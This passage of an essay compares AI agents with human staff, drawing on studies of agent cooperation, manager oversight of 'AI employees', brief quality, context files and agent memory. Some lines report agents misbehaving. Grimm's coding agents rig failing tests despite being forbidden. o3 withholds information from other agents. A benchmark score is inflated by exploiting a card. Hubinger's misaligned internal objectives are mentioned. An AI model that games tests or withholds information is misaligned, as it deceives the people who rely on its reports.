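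### Where information ends and motivation begins

Some researchers doubt that the two groups of tools can be separated neatly. According to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), research on human organisations treats monitoring and incentives as means of coordination, for cases that plans and shared information can't handle alone. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give the economists' version of the objection in *Teaming Up with AI*. Drivers need to know which side of the road to use, which is coordination, and they need a reason to stay there when crossing over would get them past slow traffic, which is cooperation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think work with agents requires both.

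They accept that it is unclear how agents respond to monetary incentives. But an agent is an algorithm that optimises some implicit objective, and people can program or train that objective. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares the reward function in a system of agents to a contract in a firm, since both set incentives. On this reading, agents have something like motivation. The developer has most of the power to change it, though, and the finance manager is usually only a customer.

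*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how hard the line is to draw in practice. Ten copies of a model played a game of 20 rounds. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and worked on two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. Asking for a piece and sending one were free. Every copy had instructions to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue, although sending a piece earned the sender nothing.

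A simple policy of asking for everything needed, answering every request and submitting at once completed about 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% of that number and OpenAI's o3 only 17%, while o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it was evidently able to do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. A small bonus for each truthful answer improved the results of models that had withheld information. Explicit rules on when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence.

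Every agent here had clear instructions and free access to the facts, yet some still failed until they were offered a bonus, which suggests a problem of motivation. But the bonus was a number in a game, and o3 has nothing to spend it on, so it may have worked as a clearer instruction by marking sending facts as part of the job. It is also unclear how much of the failure was unwillingness. In ordinary play o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, and a flood of requests could explain that drop about as well as reluctance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A manager whose agents keep facts from one another could try both remedies without first settling whether the problem is motivation.

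### Which part carries over

People who distrust the comparison with human staff object that calling agents a partial analogue of an organisation predicts little unless the theory specifies which part. Under Liu's theory, several agents should beat one when a task is easy to split and check and the agents bring different evidence. But the terms of the cost formula have no natural units, so someone has to choose the weights. The adaptive form's win in the simulation is explained by its low context costs, and the single agent's win with real models by tasks too small to justify those costs. Both explanations are reasonable, but it would have been hard to derive either result from the formula in advance.

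Accountability is one of the clearer differences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) holds that it has to rest with identifiable people or organisations that operate the agents, with records of what the agents did. It is less clear that coordination tools carry over intact. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a theory that members of human teams arrive at a shared picture of the task by repeatedly comparing notes. The theory assumes that a teammate stays much the same from one week to the next. A model update, a new system prompt or a change in stored memory can alter an agent without the user's knowledge, and comparing notes again may then widen a misunderstanding. Human colleagues are unpredictable too, but shared norms and accountability keep their behaviour within limits. If so, even checkpoints and briefings work with people partly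 because of social foundations that agents lack.

One way forward is to test the tools one at a time. For Xian and colleagues, an organisational principle H is worth adopting if it improves average performance R over a baseline principle H₀ on a given set of tasks:

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

S is the system of agents, and E is the average over the tasks. Replaying a task makes this comparison practical. The finance manager could give last quarter's brief to ten new sessions with a second agent as reviewer and to ten without, then count how many reports in each group have the right total. The result would apply to that kind of report and that model, and the manager might have to repeat the test after the next update.

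## The view that comparing agents with junior staff misleads

Liu and others who call agents a partial analogue of human staff still find the comparison somewhat useful. Other critics argue that it does harm, because someone who pictures an agent as a junior colleague will start treating it like one, and some of this treatment is wrong for a machine.

### A junior colleague and a coding assistant

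Kretz and Steinhagen (2026), in *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a “Junior Developer”*, object to a phrase they say is common in conference talks and onboarding sessions. They write real-time software for detectors and particle accelerators at GSI, a research centre in Darmstadt, and use AI assistants themselves. They compare the two kinds of worker point by point:

| | Human junior | AI coding assistant |
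|---|---|---|
| Learning | Develops judgement over months of work | Keeps nothing between sessions, and improves only through retraining |
| Understanding | Builds a causal model of the field through practice | Works from statistical associations, so coherent output is no proof of a model |
| Errors | Tend to come from inexperience, and are traceable | Include fluent, confident fabrications that are hard to predict |
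| Accountability | Answers to peers, institutions and professional norms | Has none, so it rests with the human operator |
| Uncertainty | Signals doubt and asks for help when out of depth | Expresses confidence that doesn't reliably track competence |

The entry on learning is a little too strong now that agents can keep written notes.

Kretz and Steinhagen concede that the comparison is partly right. An assistant's work, like a junior's, is uneven in quality and benefits from review and good engineering practice. But they object that people treat a partial analogy as a complete one and carry over habits that suit only a person. A good manager gives a new colleague the benefit of the doubt, coaches more than scrutinises, and expects visible growth in return.

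The finance manager's revenue report shows how the comparison could mislead. When a new analyst hands in a tidy report with regional figures that add up, the manager can reasonably take that as a sign of care, because people who are careless about one thing tend to be careless about others. An agent's report is just as tidy when the agent has counted every contract on the wrong day. A manager who reads it as a junior's work may correct two labels and send it on without checking the dates.

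Automation researchers have studied this problem for decades. Kretz and Steinhagen cite a 2004 analysis by Lee and See, who found that operators who trust a mostly reliable system too much stop monitoring it. The rare failures that get through then do more harm than they would have without the automation.

Critics of the comparison also point out that a manager can ask a junior what they were trying to do and will usually get an honest answer. With a language model, people can only infer the objective from its behaviour in the situations they tested. A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues described how a model might acquire an internal objective during training that differs from the one its developers trained it on.

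Kretz and Steinhagen also worry about how human juniors will learn. Someone who spends three days hunting a memory fault learns things that no write-up can teach, and a team that gives such work to an assistant may never produce the seniors it needs to check the assistant. They suggest muting the assistant for the first sprint (a short, fixed period of work) of some junior assignments, and having reviewers ask whether a contributor can explain a change without consulting the AI.

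### The wrong level or the wrong relationship

Some critics object mainly to the word "junior" because they find agents too skilled for it. In *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, Avdi Grimm describes telling a coding agent to use the "Table Data Gateway pattern", a standard design that puts all the code for reading and writing a database table in one place. The agent got it right the first time, whereas a junior would have needed much more guidance. But Grimm says the agent's taste and instinct will never improve, however often he corrects its work. He compares it to Jason Bourne, the film spy who has lost his memory but not his training.

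Grimm adds that agents are bad at recovering when they get stuck. An agent that can't work out why a test is failing keeps adding code and eventually rigs the test, even when he has explicitly forbidden it. He thinks this lack of self-awareness also distinguishes agents from junior staff.

In *The Robot is not a Junior Developer*, Dupont prefers to compare an agent to a talented senior developer whose every day is the first day on the team. Even very good engineers make mistakes in their first week, he notes, because they assume that the patterns they see in the code are intentional. Some are left over from a decision that the team reversed last week, and the real rules are in old messages and people's memories. A person learns these rules over time, but an agent doesn't, so before each substantial change the engineer has to decide which assumptions it will probably get wrong and supply the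 facts that correct them. Dupont warns against writing everything down, since a long file of mostly irrelevant detail can confuse the model.

The objection that agents differ from junior staff in skill is fairly easy to answer, because the manager can picture a different person. Kretz and Steinhagen accept that people will keep personifying these systems, so for them the question is "which person we have in mind". For work that depends on general expertise, Dupont's senior newcomer is a better choice than a junior. The manager would skip standard accounting and explain how this company treats refunds.

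Comparing agents with someone other than junior staff does less to answer the complaint about the relationship. Senior staff, contractors and even amnesiac spies have aims of their own and something to lose, and a manager's usual ways of building trust depend on both. This is why Kretz and Steinhagen end up calling the systems tools and asking for operators who know their limits.

The critics' practical advice is closer to Mollick's than their language suggests. Dupont says that programming with AI "is not delegation", but then asks what a talented developer with no institutional memory would need to know, which is a good question to ask before writing any brief. Kretz and Steinhagen want more review, with more attention to plausible wrong answers and assumptions changed without notice. They disagree with the practitioners about patience, mentoring and trust. Mike Taylor might reply that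 people can brief an agent well without trusting it. The critics argue that people automatically trust an agent once they start calling it a colleague, which researchers can test.

### An experiment with labels

Wiles, a professor at Boston University, and three researchers at BCG's Henderson Institute ran such a test for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

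An "AI employee" in this sense often uses the same technology as any other agent but has a formal role. The researchers imagine one called Heath Ledger that handles a finance department's invoices, has a job description and gets monthly performance reviews. A human manager must still approve each payment.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers saw budgets and HR managers saw job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

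- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's chart
- Alex, a human employee in the same position.

The documents were identical, so any consistent difference in the reviews should come from the descriptions.

To score the reviews, the researchers combined precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) with recall (the share of the errors that the manager flagged):

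F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 17 errors. A manager who flags ten passages, seven of them real errors, has a precision of 70%, a recall of 41% and an F1 of 0.52.

Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. Nearly all of them did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers added a version in which a manager who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors but lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the leadership.

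The table gives approximate results, with the estimated effect of each label added to the average for the tool label.

| | All: tool | All: AI employee | All: human | Agents on chart: tool | Agents on chart: AI employee | Agents on chart: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Errors caught | 41% | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for further review, with stakes | 46% | 48% | 45% | 50% | 72% | 36% |
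| Accountability given to self | 59 | 58 | 56 | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Accountability given to AI | 14 | 17 | 0 | 19 | 27 | 0 |

Across the whole sample, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors caught runs from about four percentage points worse to four better, so a large average effect is unlikely.

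The differences appeared among managers whose organisations already list agents on their charts. With the AI-employee label, their F1 score was 16% lower than with the tool label, and they were 44% more likely to ask for further review. They also assigned about nine fewer points of accountability to themselves and about eight more to the AI. Wiles and colleagues describe the 16% as a fall in error catching, but F1 also depends on false alarms. The share of errors caught fell by seven percentage points from 37%, a relative fall of about 19%.

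In an interview with HCAMag for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the result with a spreadsheet analogy. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think Steve had made it.

### Why the subgroup is weak evidence

Wiles and colleagues have a reason for looking at this subgroup. A manager who works with AI employees has grounds to take "ALEX-3, your direct report" seriously, while in a company without them it is just a story in an experiment. They also asked about the charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. But the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since managers with experience of AI employees might know their faults and check them more closely.

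The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations with agents on their charts, it has roughly 190 people, or a little over 60 per label. The F1 results are based on even fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers have no score.

Splitting a sample in several ways also gives chance more opportunities to produce a striking result. The March 2026 draft, which its authors marked as preliminary, divides the managers by agents on charts, daily AI use, industry and company size, and looks at four main outcomes for each. If none of these divisions mattered and the 16 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be:

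1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

This is a rough guide, because the outcomes are related and the researchers used the other three divisions to check their explanation. The pattern did not appear in any of the three. The evidence is strongest for requests for further review, where the difference in the label's effect between the two groups of managers is significant at the 1% level. The differences in accountability are significant only at the 10% level.

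The finding would be more credible if the researchers had chosen the subgroup before seeing the results. The public part of the trial's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists field, frequency of review and AI use as the factors by which they planned to balance the three groups. It doesn't mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it names this subgroup.

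Even a solid subgroup result would not show what effect the charts have, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but not which companies put agents on their charts. Companies that do so are larger, and their managers in the sample were less senior. The abstract for a talk by Wiles, MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), concludes that giving agents formal roles affects the quality of human oversight. This goes further than the experiment, which varied only what managers read about the drafter.

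### How the result spread

Many readers will have seen a simpler version of this finding. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) presented the research in Harvard Business Review, in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*. BCG's summary of the article says that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention the subgroup. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026), in MIT Technology Review, also gives 18% as the effect on people in general. That figure is close to the 19% fall in errors caught that the March draft reported, so it is probably the same subgroup result measured by recall instead of F1.

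Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applies the 16% and 44% to managers in general, and reports the survey's 23% of managers as 23% of firms. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that people who reviewed an AI employee's work worried more about losing their jobs. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on that worry, although managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate tended to feel less secure.

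Other accounts are more careful. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, says the differences were generally too small to be significant and names the subgroup. HCAMag, which covered the July 2026 version, writes that the label barely mattered for most managers.

Even within the subgroup, the requests for further review may be less worrying than they look. Kropp told Rogelberg that people were "passing the buck" and creating work for colleagues. But the average manager in the subgroup caught well under half the errors, and the rules rewarded people in that position for asking for further review. The AI-employee label made these managers review less well, but it also made them about 17 percentage points more likely to ask for the help they needed.

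### A label is not a way of managing

Supporters of the comparison can reply that the experiment tested a label, not a way of managing. Nobody wrote a brief, set a checkpoint or gave feedback, and ALEX-3 never did any work for the people who supposedly supervised it. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. In the finance version, the manager had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established one. About a quarter of the managers who got the tool description did not correctly identify who had drafted the documents.

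The results for the human label also help the supporters. In the subgroup, managers reviewed Alex's drafts best, with an F1 of 0.49 against 0.37 for ALEX-3. In the whole sample, all three labels produced almost the same score, so Krass overstates the result when he writes that managers were most careful with human work. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that people review a human subordinate's work carelessly. If the subgroup managers had treated ALEX-3 exactly as they treated Alex, they would have caught more errors. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treated the AI employee neither as a tool nor as a person.

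Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, by which he means defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, likewise thinks that delegating to an agent resembles delegating to people. He cares about the task, the controls and who stays accountable. A company could follow this advice without giving the agent a name or a place on the organization chart.

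Kretz and Steinhagen could answer that people don't easily separate the word from the habits. A company that constantly calls its agent a colleague may find it hard to keep the careful review and drop the benefit of the doubt. The subgroup result is consistent with this concern, since the label mattered only where it was part of working life, but the sample is too small to confirm it. A better test would give managers a real agent for several months and randomly vary both what the company calls it and how closely managers have to check its work.

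## Written instructions and learning on the job

An AI agent has only its training and the text in front of it. A human junior can also learn from casual conversation, ask the colleague who knows about refunds, and remember last month's mistake. Someone who directs agents has to replace these with writing, using a brief for a single job and a context file or other stored memory for lessons that should outlast it. The evidence for stored memory is considerably weaker than the evidence for briefs.

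### The parts of a brief

The finance manager's original request was one sentence long. A longer one isn't necessarily better:

> Please prepare a thorough analysis of third-quarter revenue by Thursday. Accuracy is essential. Include charts and make it look professional, because the finance director will read it.

Nearly all the added words ask for quality, which the agent would have aimed for anyway. It still has to guess what "revenue" means. A better brief settles the things the agent could get wrong:

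> The finance director will use this report to decide whether to hire more sales staff in the north. Give third-quarter revenue for each region next to the second quarter's. Spread each contract's revenue evenly over the months it covers, and subtract refunds before splitting by region. Customer 4417 in the north renewed early, so show that renewal on its own line. You may read the sales database but not change it. Deliver two pages and the spreadsheet behind them. The report is finished when the regions add up to the total and the total matches the ledger. If either check fails, or a contract has no end date, ask me instead of adjusting the figures.

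The opening sentence gives the purpose, which helps the agent make choices the manager didn't foresee. An agent that knows about the hiring decision has a reason to mention that the north depends on one large customer. The manager then states the required comparison and gives facts and definitions. The facts and definitions only need to cover what the agent couldn't find or might misread, so the manager explains how this company counts revenue but not what a contract is. The sentence about the database limits the agent's authority. Then the manager names the output and defines what counts as finished, with a test the agent can run itself. In the last sentence, the manager tells the agent when to stop and explicitly allows it to come back with a problem, which is useful because agents tend to be reluctant to challenge a request.

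All this takes perhaps ten minutes to write if the manager already knows it. A commenter on Mollick's post at One Useful Thing doubts that managers do, saying they think they know what they want until explaining it or looking at the results makes them rethink. A manager may well need two attempts to write a brief as good as the one above.

### What a fuller brief is worth

The best controlled evidence comes from Onagh and Nayebi's *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They asked 72 people to write a small Python program with ChatGPT's help. Half wrote a function that suggests meeting times, and half wrote one that checks whether a set of resources can meet a list of requests. The task descriptions deliberately left many details unspecified.

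One group went straight to prompting. A second group first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. A third group used a longer template that also covered the kinds of rule in this table.

| Kind of rule | Meaning | Example for the revenue report |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Something true of every valid result | The regions add up to the total |
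| Negative requirement | Something the result must not do | It must not count a whole contract on the day of signing |
| Edge case | An unusual input | A contract has no end date |
| Tie-breaking rule | Which of two acceptable answers to prefer | A customer with offices in two regions counts where it signed |

The researchers then ran each program against 33 hidden tests. The short template reduced failures by only 8.7%, while the long one reduced them by 47.2%. The long template also reduced failures from unsupported assumptions, the kind the finance manager's agent made, by 59.5%. People produced better programs with the long template and were more cautious about them, whereas without it they overestimated how much of their program was correct by about 23 percentage points.

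The study's design probably explains part of the effect's size. The hidden tests fell into categories such as invariants, edge cases and tie-breaks, which are also headings in the long template, so the template pointed people towards what the tests would check. A manager rarely knows in advance where a job will go wrong. The participants also used GPT-4o, an old model, and newer ones may infer more of what a brief leaves out.

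Some other results point the same way, but not all. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), an agent working alone on 51 programming tasks had a test pass rate of 88.6% when the description named the data structures and gave examples. The rate was about 33 percentage points lower when most of that detail was removed. But *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) gives cases in which a vaguer prompt led to correct code and a well-formed one did not. On one benchmark, making prompts worse had almost no net effect, possibly because gains and losses cancelled out. Extra detail seems to help when it settles a question that affects the result.

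### Asking or guessing

A junior who isn't sure what "revenue" means can ask, and so can an agent. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when part of a brief is unclear or missing. It used seven versions each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs. One version was complete, and the other six had an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked on every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

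| Unclear or missing | Example | Effect compared with the full brief |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The brief asks for "a suitable summary" when the user wants a line count | Agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often |
| Context | The brief doesn't say which data source is the authoritative one | Agents used about 66,600 more tokens per run, with no gain in success |
| Constraint | The brief doesn't mention that some profiles are off limits | Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the rules fell by 73.0 |

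The researchers held agents to rules nobody had told them, so the last row is a harsh test. It is still the most worrying row for a manager, because an agent that doesn't know a limit usually finishes the job and appears to have succeeded, whereas an agent with no goal leaves the work visibly unfinished.

Agents did sometimes ask for clarification. Nobody answered them in this experiment, so the researchers estimated what an answer would have been worth:

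gain = average of C × (F − J)

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness with the full brief. Suppose an agent asks in 40% of runs, and those runs succeed 10% of the time but would succeed 80% of the time with the full brief. Answering its questions would then raise the overall success rate by 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 28 percentage points. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the user's answers supply everything in the full brief.

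By this estimate, answering agents' questions would let them complete a lot of unfinished work but would not prevent most of the broken constraints. This is probably because an agent can tell when it hasn't been given a goal, but has no cue to ask about a rule it has never heard of. Agents also had no cue to ask about the word "revenue", because its meaning seemed obvious. So the manager can rely on questions to fill some gaps, but has to state the limits without being asked. Requests for clarification also varied more between harnesses than between models, which suggests that a manager who wants more questions should check the harness and its settings before paying for a different model.

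Asking more questions isn't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats a clarifying question as effective if the answer is likely to affect success and the user can give it. "Which font would you like?" fails the first condition. "Which database column stores the amortisation schedule?" may matter a great deal, but a finance manager probably couldn't answer it.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

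Some of what a junior learns on the job is knowledge that nobody would put into words, even if asked. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described such tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how. Polanyi added that a police witness could communicate much of this knowledge by choosing noses and mouths from a set of pictures. People can therefore pass on at least some tacit knowledge if they have a better means than description.

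Much of what the analyst picked up in three weeks could have been written down. The refund rule fits in one line, and it was missing from the brief only because nobody had thought to include it. The analyst's feeling that the northern region looked "oddly strong" is a better example of tacit knowledge. If asked for a rule, the analyst might say that growth above 10% needs an explanation, but then ignore a region that grew by 12% because it always does so in the summer.

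People build this sort of judgement partly through correction. When the manager changes two labels on a draft, the analyst works out a preference that also covers labels they have never discussed. People also learn by watching others, such as a finance director who skips the charts in a meeting and goes straight to the refunds. They learn from consequences too, so an analyst who has spent a Friday explaining a wrong total will check for that mistake for years.

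An agent in ordinary use gets some correction, but few of the other things that teach people on the job. It can read a transcript of a meeting if someone provides one. The consequences of its work usually arrive after the session has ended, for example when a finance director complains about it to somebody else.

Language models have a kind of tacit knowledge. They can write a tactful refusal or notice that a sentence is slightly off, though nobody gave them rules for either. They learned both from an enormous number of examples in training, but they lack the same kind of knowledge about the particular office they work in.

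### Why a correction doesn't last

When the manager writes "spread each contract over the months it covers", the agent follows the correction for the rest of the session and may apply it sensibly to cases the manager never mentioned, which looks very much like learning. But the correction is only text in the context window and doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so it is gone when the next session starts.

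Someone can fix this by putting the lesson into later contexts or by retraining the model, which changes its parameters. Retraining is mostly up to the developer, who does it for many customers at once and probably doesn't know this company's refund rule, so the finance manager has to store the lesson as text that can be added to later contexts.

Within a single session, agents now learn quite well. ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which a system has to work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) followed agents through 134 tasks for 12 hours each and found that the average score S rose with time t along a smooth curve:

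S(t) = Sₘₐₓ ÷ (1 + (tₘᵢd ÷ t)^β)

Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling the curve approaches, tₘᵢd is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the curve rises. For Claude Opus 4.8 the fitted values were 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93, which give a score of about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. So current agents can improve with experience, but it is difficult to carry the improvement from one job to the next.

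### Context files

Programmers have tried the simplest solution in more than 60,000 public software projects, which include a context file for agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with an overview of the project and instructions for working on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new ones from lesser-known projects whose developers had written a context file. Each agent did the tasks both without a file and with one generated by an AI model, and did the new tasks with the developers' own file as well.

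AI-generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, but neither change was statistically significant. The files also raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and increased costs by up to 19%.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. However, the study had just 17 tasks, and Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

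The agents did follow the files. In Gloaguen's tests, when the file mentioned a software tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it. General descriptions of the project were less useful. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach the relevant files as agents without one, presumably because they could find them by searching.

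These results seem to contradict the large effect of a detailed brief because the two kinds of study tested different things. Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten the descriptions of their new tasks to include precise specifications, so a context file had little to add. Khatri examined failures where the agent had nearly succeeded and traced them to a lack of skill. In one case, the program needed to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. A context file wouldn't normally cover that. The refund rule is different because it determines whether the revenue total is right, and the agent can't work it out from general knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise developers to include in context files only requirements that aren't available elsewhere in the project.

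An agent can also lose track of written instructions it has been following. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* reports that Claude Code often forgot careful specifications in CLAUDE.md during long sessions until the user reminded it. This was one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5, which is now several generations old.

### Memory from one task to the next

A context file holds what people thought to write down. Memory systems are more ambitious, since they are supposed to pick out lessons from the agent's own work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests them on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks.

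In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 queries for each. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other product groups. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

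A strong model might do well on all of this without learning anything. The researchers therefore compared each system with itself, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has captured 25% of the possible improvement. The best system tested captured about that share.

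| How the system kept its experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history of the work in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves relevant ones | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notes the model wrote for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
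| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notes the model wrote for itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

None of the purpose-built memory systems did clearly better than keeping everything. The margins of error are wide (plus or minus nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 with its full history), so the order of the top few means little. The low scores for the playbook and for GPT-5.4's notes are harder to attribute to chance. When a model condenses its experience, it has to predict which details will matter later. An analyst taking notes has the same problem, but can also remember things they never wrote down.

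An agent can't always keep its full history in context. These sequences had only tens of problems each, and a year of office work wouldn't fit in a context window. One compromise is to keep both notes and the raw record. An experimental feature in OpenAI's Codex lets GPT-6 Astra search earlier messages and tool results for details missing from its notes.

Nobody ran human learners through Continual Learning Bench, so we can't easily tell whether 25% is poor by a junior's standards. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, recounts a study by Guo and colleagues that did compare people with agents. In that study, 32 students played 709 matches of three competitive games, and 29 of them improved on measures of how they chose their moves. Four agents designed to improve themselves made only brief, interrupted gains. The agents reflected on their games, but the researchers found that they couldn't turn those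 reflections into lasting changes in play.

### Ten rounds of a board game

The newest results are better. Epoch AI, a research group, has agents repeatedly play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and mostly card-based board game. One playthrough has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Agents can keep notes between playthroughs, and only the last few playthroughs count towards the score.

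Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models did not improve over up to 30 playthroughs. They kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the rules let them use most of their attempts to experiment. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions worked better, which fits the pattern with briefs.

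By October this had changed. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Epoch thinks that more capable models take better notes. Frontier models' average scores are now above the median for the people Epoch recruited to play under similar conditions.

Part of the rise in scores came from a single overpowered card. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting it, as Ou and Yen (2026) reported in *EBR-bench update*. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch has since banned it because it let players skip most of the tactics the test is meant to measure. Finding such a shortcut is learning, but a manager would want to know whether the agent scored higher because it had learned the job or because it had found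 a way around it.

### When more writing hurts

Stored lessons can also make an agent worse. In the database test, Asawa and colleagues found that systems often kept early, mistaken conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent memory, describes experiments in which a model continually condensed its experience into written notes. These helped at first, but as they piled up, performance fell below that of an agent with no memory. The survey attributes the harm to the volume of notes rather than any one bad entry.

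A lesson that is correct for one task can worsen an agent's results on others. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a rule for repairing a certain kind of error improved results when the agent retrieved it only for the tasks it came from, but worsened them when the agent retrieved it for every task. The finance manager could easily create such a rule by storing "show early renewals on a separate line", which was right for one large customer in one quarter. A year later, the report might have forty extra lines for renewals nobody cares about. The analyst would have understood that the original renewal had its own line because it was big enough to mislead readers.

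Written instructions therefore need maintenance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring what a context file does and maintaining it like any other part of a system's configuration. One of its examples is a file that records failures. Such a record makes it easier to see why a rule exists and whether it still applies. The finance manager could similarly add a date and a reason to each stored correction, and delete the ones that have expired.

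### The assistant and the senior engineer

A well-kept file still contains only what someone decided the agent should know. Edward Yang, a software engineer, thinks the larger problem is knowing what a job needs without being told. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, he imagines asking a coding agent for a simple calculator program. The user would be baffled if the agent also built automated tests, crash reports and a system for collecting usage data, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the user planned to release the calculator to the public. A senior engineer decides from the context what the same request requires in each case.

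Telling a model to act like a senior engineer doesn't solve this. A senior person who joins a company to lead a large project spends the first weeks reading code, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. Yang sees three ways an agent might get the same understanding. People could write down enough context for a smart model to infer the rest, though they would have to start again for each project. They could teach the agent to gather context itself, sometimes by interviewing staff. Or researchers could solve continual learning, so that an agent learns on the job as a person does.

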